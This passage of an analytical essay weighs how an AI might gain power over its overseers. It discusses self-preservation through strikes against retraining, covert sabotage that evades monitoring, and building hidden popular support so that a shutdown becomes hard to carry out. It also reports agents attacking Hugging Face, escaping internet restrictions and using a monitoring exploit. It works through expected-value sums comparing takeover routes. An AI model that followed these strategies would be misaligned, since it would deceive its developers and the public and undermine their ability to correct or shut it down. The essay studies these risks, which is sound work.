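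The developer can withdraw all the copies at once, whereas a human campaign rarely loses everyone to a single decision. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated HPIM, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. This stopped the agents that had joined the message board as well as those that had refused or had never heard of it. In the simple model, a challenger that had gone from 10 to 50 by adding copies would drop to zero.

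Suspicion doesn't always have this result. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it remained in use, and OpenAI gave the investigators access to it to analyse the transcripts. A developer will presumably find it easier to shelve a research model that few people use than one its customers pay for.

The investigators needed that help because no human could have read so many long transcripts in six days. But Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary left out that an action was plainly malicious. METR found no instance of Sol lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them. If copies of a suspect model help investigate it, the investigation may share its biases even when the copies hide nothing. Using a model from a different developer would reduce this risk.

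### Running on other people's computers

A challenger inside a large company might not need to create copies, because the company would already be running them. OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues described deployments of millions of instances. A challenger that controlled a fraction of a deployment that size might be able to run the petition drive in the earlier calculation, which needed 100,000 copies for about 14 hours.

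But the company can also take the computers away. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them before they had used up their computing budgets. Activity on the board fell sharply. Some of the remaining agents later found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one mistook the loss of access for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

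An escaped challenger would have to find capacity elsewhere. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that some models can already copy themselves from start to finish in simplified tests, while smaller ones can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that relies on two 2025 studies, concludes that the gap between the component tasks and realistic replication "remains substantial".

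Even if that gap closes, the copies will still need computers to run on. A challenger could rent them, but it would need money and an account that the provider could close. It could take over other people's machines, but their owners might notice and disconnect them. Small machines scattered around the world would be harder to shut down, but they could run only small models, and slowly. With fixed computing capacity, the challenger would also have to choose between more copies and more capable ones, since it could run only a tenth as many copies of a model that needs ten times as much computing power per copy.

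Other people can therefore lower the limit that the cap of 50 represents in the simple model. They can refuse to rent out computers, secure the ones they own, or switch them off. The computers also stop working unless someone keeps them powered and repaired.

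## Which side depends on the other's work

The people who keep an AI challenger's computers running have some power over it, and how much depends on whether it could find somebody else to do the job. The sociologist Emerson (1962) generalized this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and argued that this power equals B's dependence on A.

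B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily and cheaply B could get it elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on the only bank in town that will lend, and much less on one bank out of ten. Dependence usually runs both ways, so Emerson describes a relationship with a pair of equations, in which *P* is power and *D* is dependence:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

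*P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B)

A has the advantage if the first quantity is larger. If the two are equal, neither side dominates, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other.

Emerson also lists four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker side can learn to want less of what the stronger side provides, or find another source of it. It can make the stronger side value the relationship more, for example by offering it status. Or it can take away the stronger side's alternatives by joining forces with others who provide the same thing, as workers do when they form a union. An employer can easily replace one worker who walks out, but would struggle to replace the whole workforce.

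### What AI needs from people

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent is likely to develop an interest in preserving itself, whatever goal it starts with. Such an AI would have strong reason to seek electricity, working computers and permission to use them, and people currently supply nearly all of these.

| What an AI needs | Who could withhold it | How soon the AI would notice |
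|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Developers, courts and regulators | As soon as someone enforced the order |
| Electricity and cooling | Grid and data-centre staff | Within hours or days, once backup fuel ran out |
| Transport of fuel and parts | Drivers and ships' crews | Within days or months, depending on stocks |
| Repairs | Technicians | Gradually, as machines failed |
| New chips | Chip factories and their suppliers | Over several years |
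| Legal title to money and equipment | The people or companies that hold it | When someone disputed it or froze an account |

An electricity company can therefore threaten a challenger more immediately than a chip factory can. Without new chips, the challenger could keep running on its old ones for years, though it would fall behind opponents who could still buy them.

Repairs fall in between. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training a model on about 16,000 of Meta's chips. It attributes more than three-quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. But software handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene substantially only three times. A data centre might therefore run for some time without technicians, slowly losing capacity, until a fault occurred that software could not work around.

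Until robots can match people at physical work, an AI would need people for most of these jobs. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, but most repeat a few movements in a space engineers have arranged for them. Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They had worked ten-hour shifts for months, and their forearms broke down more often than any other component.

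Robots have probably improved since then, but loading parts at one workstation is still much easier than repairing a substation after a storm. Robots also need repairs, so a challenger that wanted to manage without people would need machines that could maintain each other and eventually build their replacements. Even if it could run a data centre without people to do repairs, it might still need them to make chips, because chipmaking depends on suppliers of specialised machines, chemicals and lenses in many countries.

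Emerson asks whether people value a physicist above a plumber because physics contributes more to society or because physicists are harder to replace. An AI that could do its own physics but couldn't fix a leaking cooling pipe would have good reason to value the plumber.

### Labour without support

A plumber can work for an AI without supporting it or even knowing that it is the customer. An AI challenger with money could place an order through a company, and the plumber would be doing an ordinary job. Much of the labour it needs would not require an order. The engineers who keep a regional grid running for homes and hospitals also supply every data centre connected to it. To withhold electricity from an AI, they would have to know which building it was running in and cut off that building's power.

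In Sharp's theory, power depends on cooperation, and people can cooperate with something they dislike or have never heard of. An AI could therefore depend completely on human labour while having no human supporters.

A challenger that hires workers needs somebody to hold the bank account, since AI systems generally cannot own property or sign contracts. A bank or court could freeze that account, workers might leave if they found out who was paying them, and a government could make the work illegal. The challenger could try to compel workers instead, but it would then depend on human or machine enforcers.

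Individual workers may have little leverage even when the AI badly needs their work. If a thousand technicians in a city can replace a failed power supply, the AI can do without any one of them, though each worker matters much more for a job like repairing a particular transformer that only six people can do. The thousand technicians would need to refuse together to use their leverage, so they would face the same collective action problems as any human movement. They would also need to agree that the AI was dangerous, which could be hard if it paid well and had not yet done visible harm.

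### Whether AI systems could go on strike

People also depend on AI, and AI developers may depend on it more than most. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026. OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the agents would be doing about three-quarters of the work:

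3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 1) ≈ 76 percent

That is a big assumption, and both companies were measuring their own use of a product they sell. The share of work that AI does is also not the same as dependence in Emerson's sense. A company that lost its agents would move its human programmers to the most important tasks and drop the least important ones, so it could lose 80 percent of its code but much less than 80 percent of the value. However, programmers who had not written much code for a year might be slow to start again, especially if AI had written most of the software they now had to maintain.

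Suppose an AI system refused to work until its owner met a demand, such as a promise not to retrain it. This would be a form of nonviolent resistance with no human participants. The AI would have some advantages over human strikers, since it would have no family to feed or wages to lose, and all its copies could stop at the same moment.

But a striking AI would still be running on its owner's computers, and the owner could retrain the model, go back to an earlier version, or replace it with a rival. Suppose that a strike costs a company $10 million a day and that a replacement would take 11 days to install:

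$10 million × 11 = $110 million

The company has a financial reason to give in only if the demand would cost it less than $110 million. If a rival's model could immediately do 80 percent of the work, the daily loss would fall to $2 million and the total to $22 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a strike works only if interruptions are expensive and replacement is slow. A company that expected further demands would have reason to hold out longer than these losses alone would justify.

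When a developer's model goes on strike, rival models help its customers more than they help the developer. An accountancy firm can switch to another supplier in an afternoon, but the developer loses the firm's business. This would put real pressure on the developer to end the strike. But it could do so by replacing the model, and customers who had been let down might well prefer that to a negotiated settlement. If the model had been doing work for a hospital, the public would probably be angry with the AI as well as with the company.

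Replacing a model that refuses to work could fail. An earlier version might refuse too, and retraining might teach the model to hide its objections. The company might also need AI to do the retraining or to secure its systems in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expected models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If those models also refused, the company would have fewer alternatives. An AI strike would therefore be strongest if several developers' systems joined it, but there is little evidence that they would cooperate across companies.

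A developer could also weaken a strike by wanting less work from its AI. Constantin notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on the same day the company reported its 3.1 agent workdays. A company that had decided to slow its AI research would lose less if its research agents stopped work.

An open refusal would also show the developer that the model disagreed with it and about what, which is useful to a company looking for AI systems with aims of their own. A challenger could hide its disagreement by working slowly or badly while pretending to try. This sabotage might damage its owner, but it would give the challenger no bargaining power, because the owner couldn't meet a demand it didn't know about.

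Even a secret go-slow would have to evade the developer's monitoring, which has had gaps. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

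### What happened when OpenAI stopped its own agents

OpenAI went without some of its AI labour after an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions on 20 September 2026. It stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it defined tool use broadly. A model without tools can still answer questions, but it can't run code or search files, so it can do little of an agent's work.

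CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days. That count seems to begin on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause after that, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days.

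No public estimate of the pause's cost seems to exist. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual developer conference was still due to take place on 29 September. The day before, the company announced that it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This should not count as a cost of the pause, because the reason for the delay was the model's own behaviour, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

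Events from the summer provide slightly more evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued. In August, OpenAI said that meeting stricter security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that burden came from engineering work that a strike might not require, but interrupting research was evidently still hard on the company.

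OpenAI still used some agents in September. It had teams of them try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Some of the flaws let agents move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems before it resumed training, so AI did part of the work that made it safe to use AI again, and the company might not have had that help in a real strike.

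The episode suggests that a leading developer can survive without much of its most advanced AI labour for a week and a half, about as long as many companies close at Christmas. It is much weaker evidence about an interruption of several months, or one that began without warning and also affected customers. OpenAI chose when to stop, which work to exempt and when to start again, and a company facing a strike would have none of these choices.

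OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model that had got round the restrictions. A developer might likewise refuse to resume training a model that went on strike, which would give an AI that wanted to preserve itself a strong reason not to strike.

In September, OpenAI rather than the agents withheld the agents' work, and for now AI labour will probably become a source of leverage in this way, through companies that can withhold it. If a government came to rely on one company's AI for tax collection or defence, the company could threaten to switch it off. The AI itself would gain that leverage only if it could refuse its owner and stop the owner from replacing it.

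### Losing leverage without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power as institutions came to need them less, even if no AI ever went on strike. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI became cheaper or better at these roles, competition would push institutions to replace people with it. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty might lose its customers to one that didn't.

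Each replacement would give institutions a little less reason to care what people wanted. The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that had grown rich from automation could spend money on politics and obtain laws that favoured more of it, while AI-made news and entertainment could make the result seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people might eventually be unable to reverse the process, even though nobody had planned it and no AI had tried to seize power.

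Emerson describes the same thing on a much smaller scale. Two children who have only each other to play with tend to take turns choosing the game. If one of them meets a third child, he needs his original playmate less, and Emerson predicts that he will gradually dominate their games, even if neither child understands why.

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped create them, though Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

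Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument can point out that people can have power without working. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid of them because they vote and own property. People who lost their jobs to AI could in principle keep power in the same way. However, pensioners vote in countries that still depend on working people, who would object if the government cancelled an election. Nobody knows how secure votes and property would be in a country where the government needed hardly anyone's work.

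Another objection is that AI could help people protect themselves. If everyone had an assistant that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. The objection is serious because the argument is supposed to hold even when AI systems do what their users ask. But faithful assistants would not remove the competition between their users. A company director's assistant might tell her that automation was bad for society, and she might still automate because her rivals were going to.

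People may also keep more of their jobs than the argument assumes. Even if AI were better at everything, computing capacity would be limited, so it could make sense to use AI where its advantage was greatest and leave other work to people. But the people who kept their jobs might still lose leverage, since workers can't win much by striking if their employer could replace them at slightly higher cost.

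The argument that people would lose influence is more convincing than the argument that the loss would be permanent. Institutions would probably pay less attention to people they needed less. Whether the loss would become permanent depends on how quickly AI replaced people and whether people used their remaining influence in time.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, also expect people who become economically useless to lose their bargaining power, first over the economy and then over society and politics. They argue that the timing is worrying because AI replaces some occupations before others, and people whose jobs still seem safe have little immediate reason to help those who are losing theirs. Their example is digital artists, many of whom dismissed the threat from image generators in 2022 and were losing income a year later.

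They illustrate the cost of this disunity with a model of a conflict between two movements, one that wants AI to assist workers and one that wants it to replace them. Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, and the two sides fight a series of battles in which one part faces one part. Suppose that the replacement movement is united and twice as strong, while the workers' movement has *m* parts. The workers' chance of winning overall is then:

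(1 − (2*m*)ᵐ) ÷ (1 − (2*m*)ᵐ⁺¹)

This gives about 33 percent if the workers are united, 24 percent if they are split in two and 17 percent if they are split in three. The conclusion is partly built into the model, because separate groups can't help each other in a battle, whereas real unions sometimes do. But the model shows why a movement that waits until each occupation is directly affected may be fighting with a fraction of its strength.

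If people lost their leverage this way, most of the methods that nonviolent campaigns have relied on would become weaker. Strikes would do little damage, and a government that collected its taxes from a few AI companies could tolerate a tax revolt. Boycotts would be weaker too. Black South Africans could put pressure on white-owned shops because they earned wages that the shops wanted. People who lived on a government allowance could still refuse to buy things, but the government could stop the allowance in response.

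## When human supporters would be worth having

For now, people can switch off an AI challenger, so it has reason to want supporters even if its copies could do all its work. A government may hesitate to shut down an AI that millions of its citizens love or rely on. KAP, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025) that in some circumstances an AI would do best to build this protection before trying anything else. The "memetic cocoon" is a political, religious or social movement that would strongly deter a shutdown.

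### The case for building support first

In the version of December 2025, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may spend a long time at an intermediate level of ability, where they can influence what people believe but can't safely seize physical infrastructure.
2. An AI at that level may need so much computing power that it can run only in a handful of large data centres, where people can shut it down.
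3. As long as they can, people are a threat to any AI whose aims differ from theirs.
4. An attempt to seize physical control would provoke a shutdown, so it would be a mistake unless it was sure to succeed.
5. People are open to persuasion, as the mass ideologies of the past few centuries show, and words and pictures cost an AI very little.
6. The AI should therefore build support in small steps, each of which wins some people over with little risk of a backlash.

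KAP also describes one way this might unfold. The AI's early messages would be ironic enough that it could deny meaning them, and its developer would tolerate them because they kept users engaged. The movement would then start giving its members income and a sense of belonging, which would attract people who cared little about its beliefs. Once the movement had political representation and other people depended on what it produced, the AI could ask its followers to build the machines it needed. By then, a government that shut it down would be harming a large and apparently happy population. KAP offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim it is the most likely path.

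The AI would tell different people different things. Some followers would worship it, others would treat the worship as a metaphor for a good economic partnership, and the most cynical would have concluded that the AI was going to win. KAP argues that the more sophisticated followers would have a reason to keep quiet, because they would benefit from what the others believed. Their silence could prevent the disputes that might be expected if followers discussed their beliefs.

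KAP considers and rejects a plan to win over a few company insiders instead. Unless the AI won over all the important people at about the same time, the company might split, and governments or the public could still intervene.

The fourth step is too strong as stated, since a gamble can be worth taking even if it might fail. The fifth relies on leaders who succeeded and omits the many who failed. In a 2026 revision, KAP suggests that perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public will readily adopt fanatical new beliefs, but cites no study for this. The experiments on AI persuasion found that most of the effect of one conversation fades within months, so the AI would need a movement whose members kept reinforcing each other's beliefs.

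### Whether the events of 2026 fit

KAP acknowledges that the argument depends on slow progress and few rival AIs. It credits another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, with the objection that if many developers can build an AI capable of a quick takeover, one of those AIs will probably attempt it before a slow movement has achieved much. In late 2025, KAP rated the condition of few rivals at only 2 out of 10, where 10 would favour the threat most.

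The events of 2026 mostly support that low rating. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations that summer, so no single system was far ahead of all the others. Developers also keep training new models, any of which might have aims that conflict with the challenger's. If its plan took years, the challenger could end up competing with more capable successors.

AI systems in 2026 better fit the description of intermediate ability. They could out-argue expert humans and break into computer networks, but none had shown that it could keep control of infrastructure once people noticed. It is much less clear that this period will last long. AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies, which could speed up progress, though people still direct the work.

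A reader of a later version of the essay, *Toddler Shoggoth Has Plenty Of Raw Material*, drew a different lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. Over a long enough period, people are likely to detect even a very careful AI. It would therefore gain most by making them reluctant to act on what they found:

chance of shutdown = chance of detection × chance of shutdown if detected

If both chances on the right are 90 percent, the AI has an 81 percent chance of being shut down. If popular support lowers the second to 30 percent, the chance of shutdown falls to 27 percent, even though the AI is no better at hiding.

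A little evidence suggests that being useful may protect an AI from being withdrawn better than being loved. OpenAI shelved HPIM but kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, and it retired GPT-4o despite that model's devoted following. But Sol played a much smaller part in the attack than HPIM, and GPT-4o had few daily users left by the end, which could also explain these decisions.

Developers may also be able to satisfy some supporters with small concessions. Another reader of KAP's essay suggested that developers promise to archive the models they withdraw. This would reassure people who worry about a model's welfare without keeping the model running, and it would separate these supporters from those who want the AI to have power.

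### Weighing an attempt against the alternatives

Whether a risky takeover attempt is worthwhile for an AI depends on what it could have instead. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without trying to take over. He considers how much the AI likes that alternative, how much it would value having taken over, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

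A simplified version of the comparison is that the AI attempts a takeover if:

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *B*

Here *p* is its chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values it places on success and failure, *I* is how bad it considers the means, and *B* is the value of its best alternative.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover mostly assumed an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. For such an AI, *p* is close to 1 and failure hardly matters. It can also find a method it doesn't object to, so even a slight preference for being in charge is enough. For a weaker AI, every term matters. Carlsmith uses an old example in which an AI that wants to make one paperclip takes over the world to make sure the paperclip exists. The plan would look much less attractive if the attempt carried even a 1 percent chance that somebody would destroy the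 paperclip.

Recruiting supporters may appeal to an AI that objects to violence. A model trained never to harm anyone might refuse to sabotage a power station but see nothing wrong with making a political argument. If its training had also made it unwilling to deceive people, it would have to be open about its aims and would probably win fewer supporters.

A slow plan also requires an AI that cares about the long term. An AI that cares only about finishing this week's task gains nothing from a campaign that will succeed in three years. Carlsmith notes in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that many of the tasks people want AI to do are short, but some are long, such as helping a company grow over five years.

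### When the less likely route is better

Suppose that an AI values success at 100, its present situation at 60, and a failure that ends in its shutdown at 0. A fast attempt to seize power has a 55 percent chance of success and otherwise gets it shut down:

0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 = 55

A slow campaign for popular support has a 50 percent chance of success, a 40 percent chance of leaving the AI where it started, and a 10 percent chance of getting it shut down:

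0.50 × 100 + 0.40 × 60 + 0.10 × 0 = 74

The AI does better with the campaign than with the fast attempt, even though the campaign is less likely to succeed, because most failed campaigns leave the AI no worse off. The fast attempt is worse even than doing nothing, which is worth 60. The fast attempt would need a 74 percent chance of success to match the campaign.

All these numbers are invented, and changing one assumption at a time can change the answer.

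| Assumption | Do nothing | Fast attempt | Slow campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 | 55 | 74 |
| Every failed campaign ends in shutdown | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| The present situation is worth only 5 | 5 | 55 | 52 |
| A 20 percent chance each year, for three years, that the developer replaces the AI | 31 | 55 | 38 |

The campaign is the best choice only with the original figures, in which four in five failed campaigns would leave the AI no worse off. If fewer than one in three did, the AI would do better to leave things as they were.

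The third row matters because people disagree about how much an AI with different values would like any peaceful alternative. One reader who replied to Carlsmith guessed that such an AI would place almost no value on any of them, in which case it would have little to lose by trying the fast route. Giving AI systems a situation they value could therefore prevent reckless attempts, but preventing campaigns might require a situation they value much more. In this example, doing nothing is better for the AI than the fast attempt once its present situation is worth more than 55, but better than the campaign only above about 83.

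In the last row, the AI has limited time to act before it is replaced. An average nonviolent campaign lasts about three years, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for less than half that time. An AI would have reason to hurry unless it expected its successors to share its aims.

### Whether detected persuasion would be punished lightly

KAP expects persuasion to be less risky for an AI than an attack, because people notice open threats sooner than gradual changes in opinion and because companies profit from products that hold people's attention. OpenAI's decisions fit this. It kept offering GPT-4o after withdrawing the flattering update, but it shelved HPIM after the attack on Hugging Face.

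But nobody thought that GPT-4o was flattering people to gain power. A developer that found such a plan in a model would have good reason to treat the persuasion as seriously as an attack. The public might agree. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw a chatbot's hidden instructions supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind it.

A mass campaign also leaves a lot of evidence. If an AI on its developer's servers held the 12 million conversations in the earlier petition example, the developer might have 12 million transcripts to search. Early discovery would be especially damaging because the AI would not yet have enough supporters to make anyone hesitate. The original figures therefore look too generous for a secret campaign, but they are more plausible for an open one with a modest demand, such as a promise not to delete old models.

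### Getting rich instead

Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's framework, argues that many AIs would do better to trade with people than to overthrow them, even if their values were very different from ours. A war uses up resources and can end in defeat, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Barnett expects any future war for control of the world would probably have coalitions of people and AIs on both sides.

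He adds that a takeover doesn't necessarily become more attractive as it becomes easier, because the AI may also gain less from it. People too weak to resist an AI can't get in its way much either, so it may gain little by removing them. If lawful trade were worth 90 in the earlier example, the AI would do best to keep trading, since a fast attempt would still be worth 55 and a campaign that could fall back on trade would be worth 86.

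Barnett notes that his values differ from those of almost everyone on Earth, yet nobody has violently disempowered him, which is some evidence that differing values need not lead to conquest. But people are roughly equal in strength and need one another's work, and humans have rarely compromised with much weaker animals. People could also threaten an AI indirectly by building a rival. And if the AI expected to use the world's resources for millions of years, the losses from even a very destructive war might seem small to it.

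The lawful route has a more immediate difficulty, which is that people would have to change the law before an AI could own anything. An AI that wanted to become rich this way would therefore have a strong reason to seek mass support, and could do so openly. It would still need that support afterwards, because if AIs owned most of a country's capital but had no vote, a government could tax their wealth away unless enough voters objected.

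### Whether power won by consent is a takeover

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo, whose earlier post described software for spreading ideologies, replied to Barnett that people should worry about peaceful takeovers too. He suggested that AIs might invent an ideology so compelling that people would willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. Or they might bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build so many factories on the sea floor that the oceans boiled.

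Barnett answered that honest persuasion is very hard to tell from propaganda in speculative cases, and that most realistic cases would fall between the two. He preferred to argue about violent or unlawful takeovers, and conceded that his argument did not cover a lawful one in which people voluntarily handed over control. He considered boiling the oceans both violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo suggested replacing the bribes with legal lobbying, and noted that people don't usually call coal companies' pollution violence.

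Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to a takeover. By that definition, the movement KAP imagines is part of a takeover attempt even if people join it willingly. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not be a takeover attempt if no AI had planned it, though people might end up just as powerless.

An agent can also have power without having overcome any opposition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but who would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order. An AI to which everyone deferred would be in a similar position, even if it had never forced anyone to do anything.

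It may be more useful to ask whether people knew what they were agreeing to and could still change their minds. KAP's movement would fail both tests, because the AI hides its aims and eventually makes a shutdown almost unthinkable. If an AI openly asked for authority over a city's transport for two years, and the city kept a working off-switch, most people would probably not call that a takeover. They might reconsider if the AI also supplied most of the information voters used to decide whether to renew the arrangement.

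In the 2026 revision, KAP proposes that developers train AI systems to respect a society's right to choose its own values. This would be hard to specify, since any good argument about ethics may change someone's values. KAP also accepts a reader's point that a company could order its AI to make the public more favourable to AI. An AI that obeyed would not be seeking power against its developer's wishes, but the public might have just as much reason to object.

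### Whether an AI would want power that badly

All of these plans require an AI that wants power enough to go to considerable trouble for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often infer too quickly that because power would be useful to an AI, the AI would pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that an AI would disempower humanity therefore has to show that the AI cares too little about other things for them to stop it.

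Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, roughly, keeping more options open is better for most possible sets of values. Suppose, for example, that an AI can be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If it values the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on.

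Thorstad objects that training doesn't produce values at random. He also imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which an AI can enter but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offered nine outcomes and staying outside offered three, the same reasoning would suggest that the AI would choose Dreamland three times out of four. But a sensible AI would notice that the nine outcomes were much the same. The number of outcomes is therefore a poor guide to what an AI will choose, including when one of the choices is being switched off.

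Thorstad is also encouraged by how well language models understand moral limits. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers. Even so, harming a software project to finish a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no existing example shows an AI willing to do that.

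Tarsney defends a more limited version of the claim. An AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power would usually be tempted to seek it, unless the AI expected to do very well without it or the drawbacks were very large. In a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky, the usefulness of power is a much weaker guide to what an AI will do. KAP's argument is therefore stronger if there are few rivals, but a fast attempt to take power would also be more likely to work in that case. The argument is strongest for an AI that can realistically hope to dominate the world one day but is still too weak to try.

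### What historical success rates can say about AI

The success rates of 53 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones can't be used to forecast an AI challenger's chances. The data are open to doubt, and all of those campaigns were made up of people opposing governments staffed by people. The rates also leave out what a challenger would lose by failing, which was the deciding factor in the earlier example. And they count a campaign as a success if it removed a government, regardless of who ruled next. An AI could help its supporters bring down a government and still be barred from the election they held afterward.

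How much of the rest of the record is useful depends on whom or what the AI relies on.

An AI that needs people in the streets faces most of the problems of a human movement. Its success would still depend partly on whether ordinary people can join safely, whether they come from many parts of society, and whether soldiers know any of them. The success rate of less than 34 percent since 2010 is a better starting point than 53 percent because it reflects how governments now respond. An AI could reach people more cheaply than past organisers could, but its recruits might hardly know each other and might leave if they discovered a hidden aim. For an AI that has to conceal its purpose, these disadvantages probably outweigh the cheaper outreach.

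**A few gatekeepers.** The size of past campaigns has little relevance to an AI that needs help from only three engineers. Research on coups is more useful, especially on how plotters persuade others that they have already won and how rulers divide their forces to prevent coups. The comparison is loose, because most coup plotters are officers whom other soldiers already obey. The Philippine mutiny of 1986 shows why even a small conspiracy might want a crowd, since the officers needed civilians to protect them once the regime had discovered their plot. If an AI's secret approaches to engineers were discovered, it might need similar protection, but it would be late to start looking for supporters then.

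The participation advantage doesn't apply to an AI that can add copies without persuading anyone, and those copies would have no relatives in the police. The success rate of violent campaigns isn't a good guide either, since guerrillas also have to recruit people and often rely on villagers for food and shelter. Research on dependence is still useful, because the AI would need people to keep its computers running. The record of armed groups also suggests that attacks by copies would tend to unite the other side.

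Copies of an AI would also lack the protection that the Belgrade crowd had. An engineer told to delete a hundred thousand of them would have no reason to hesitate unless he believed that deleting them was wrong, and to convince him of that, the AI would still have to win human support.
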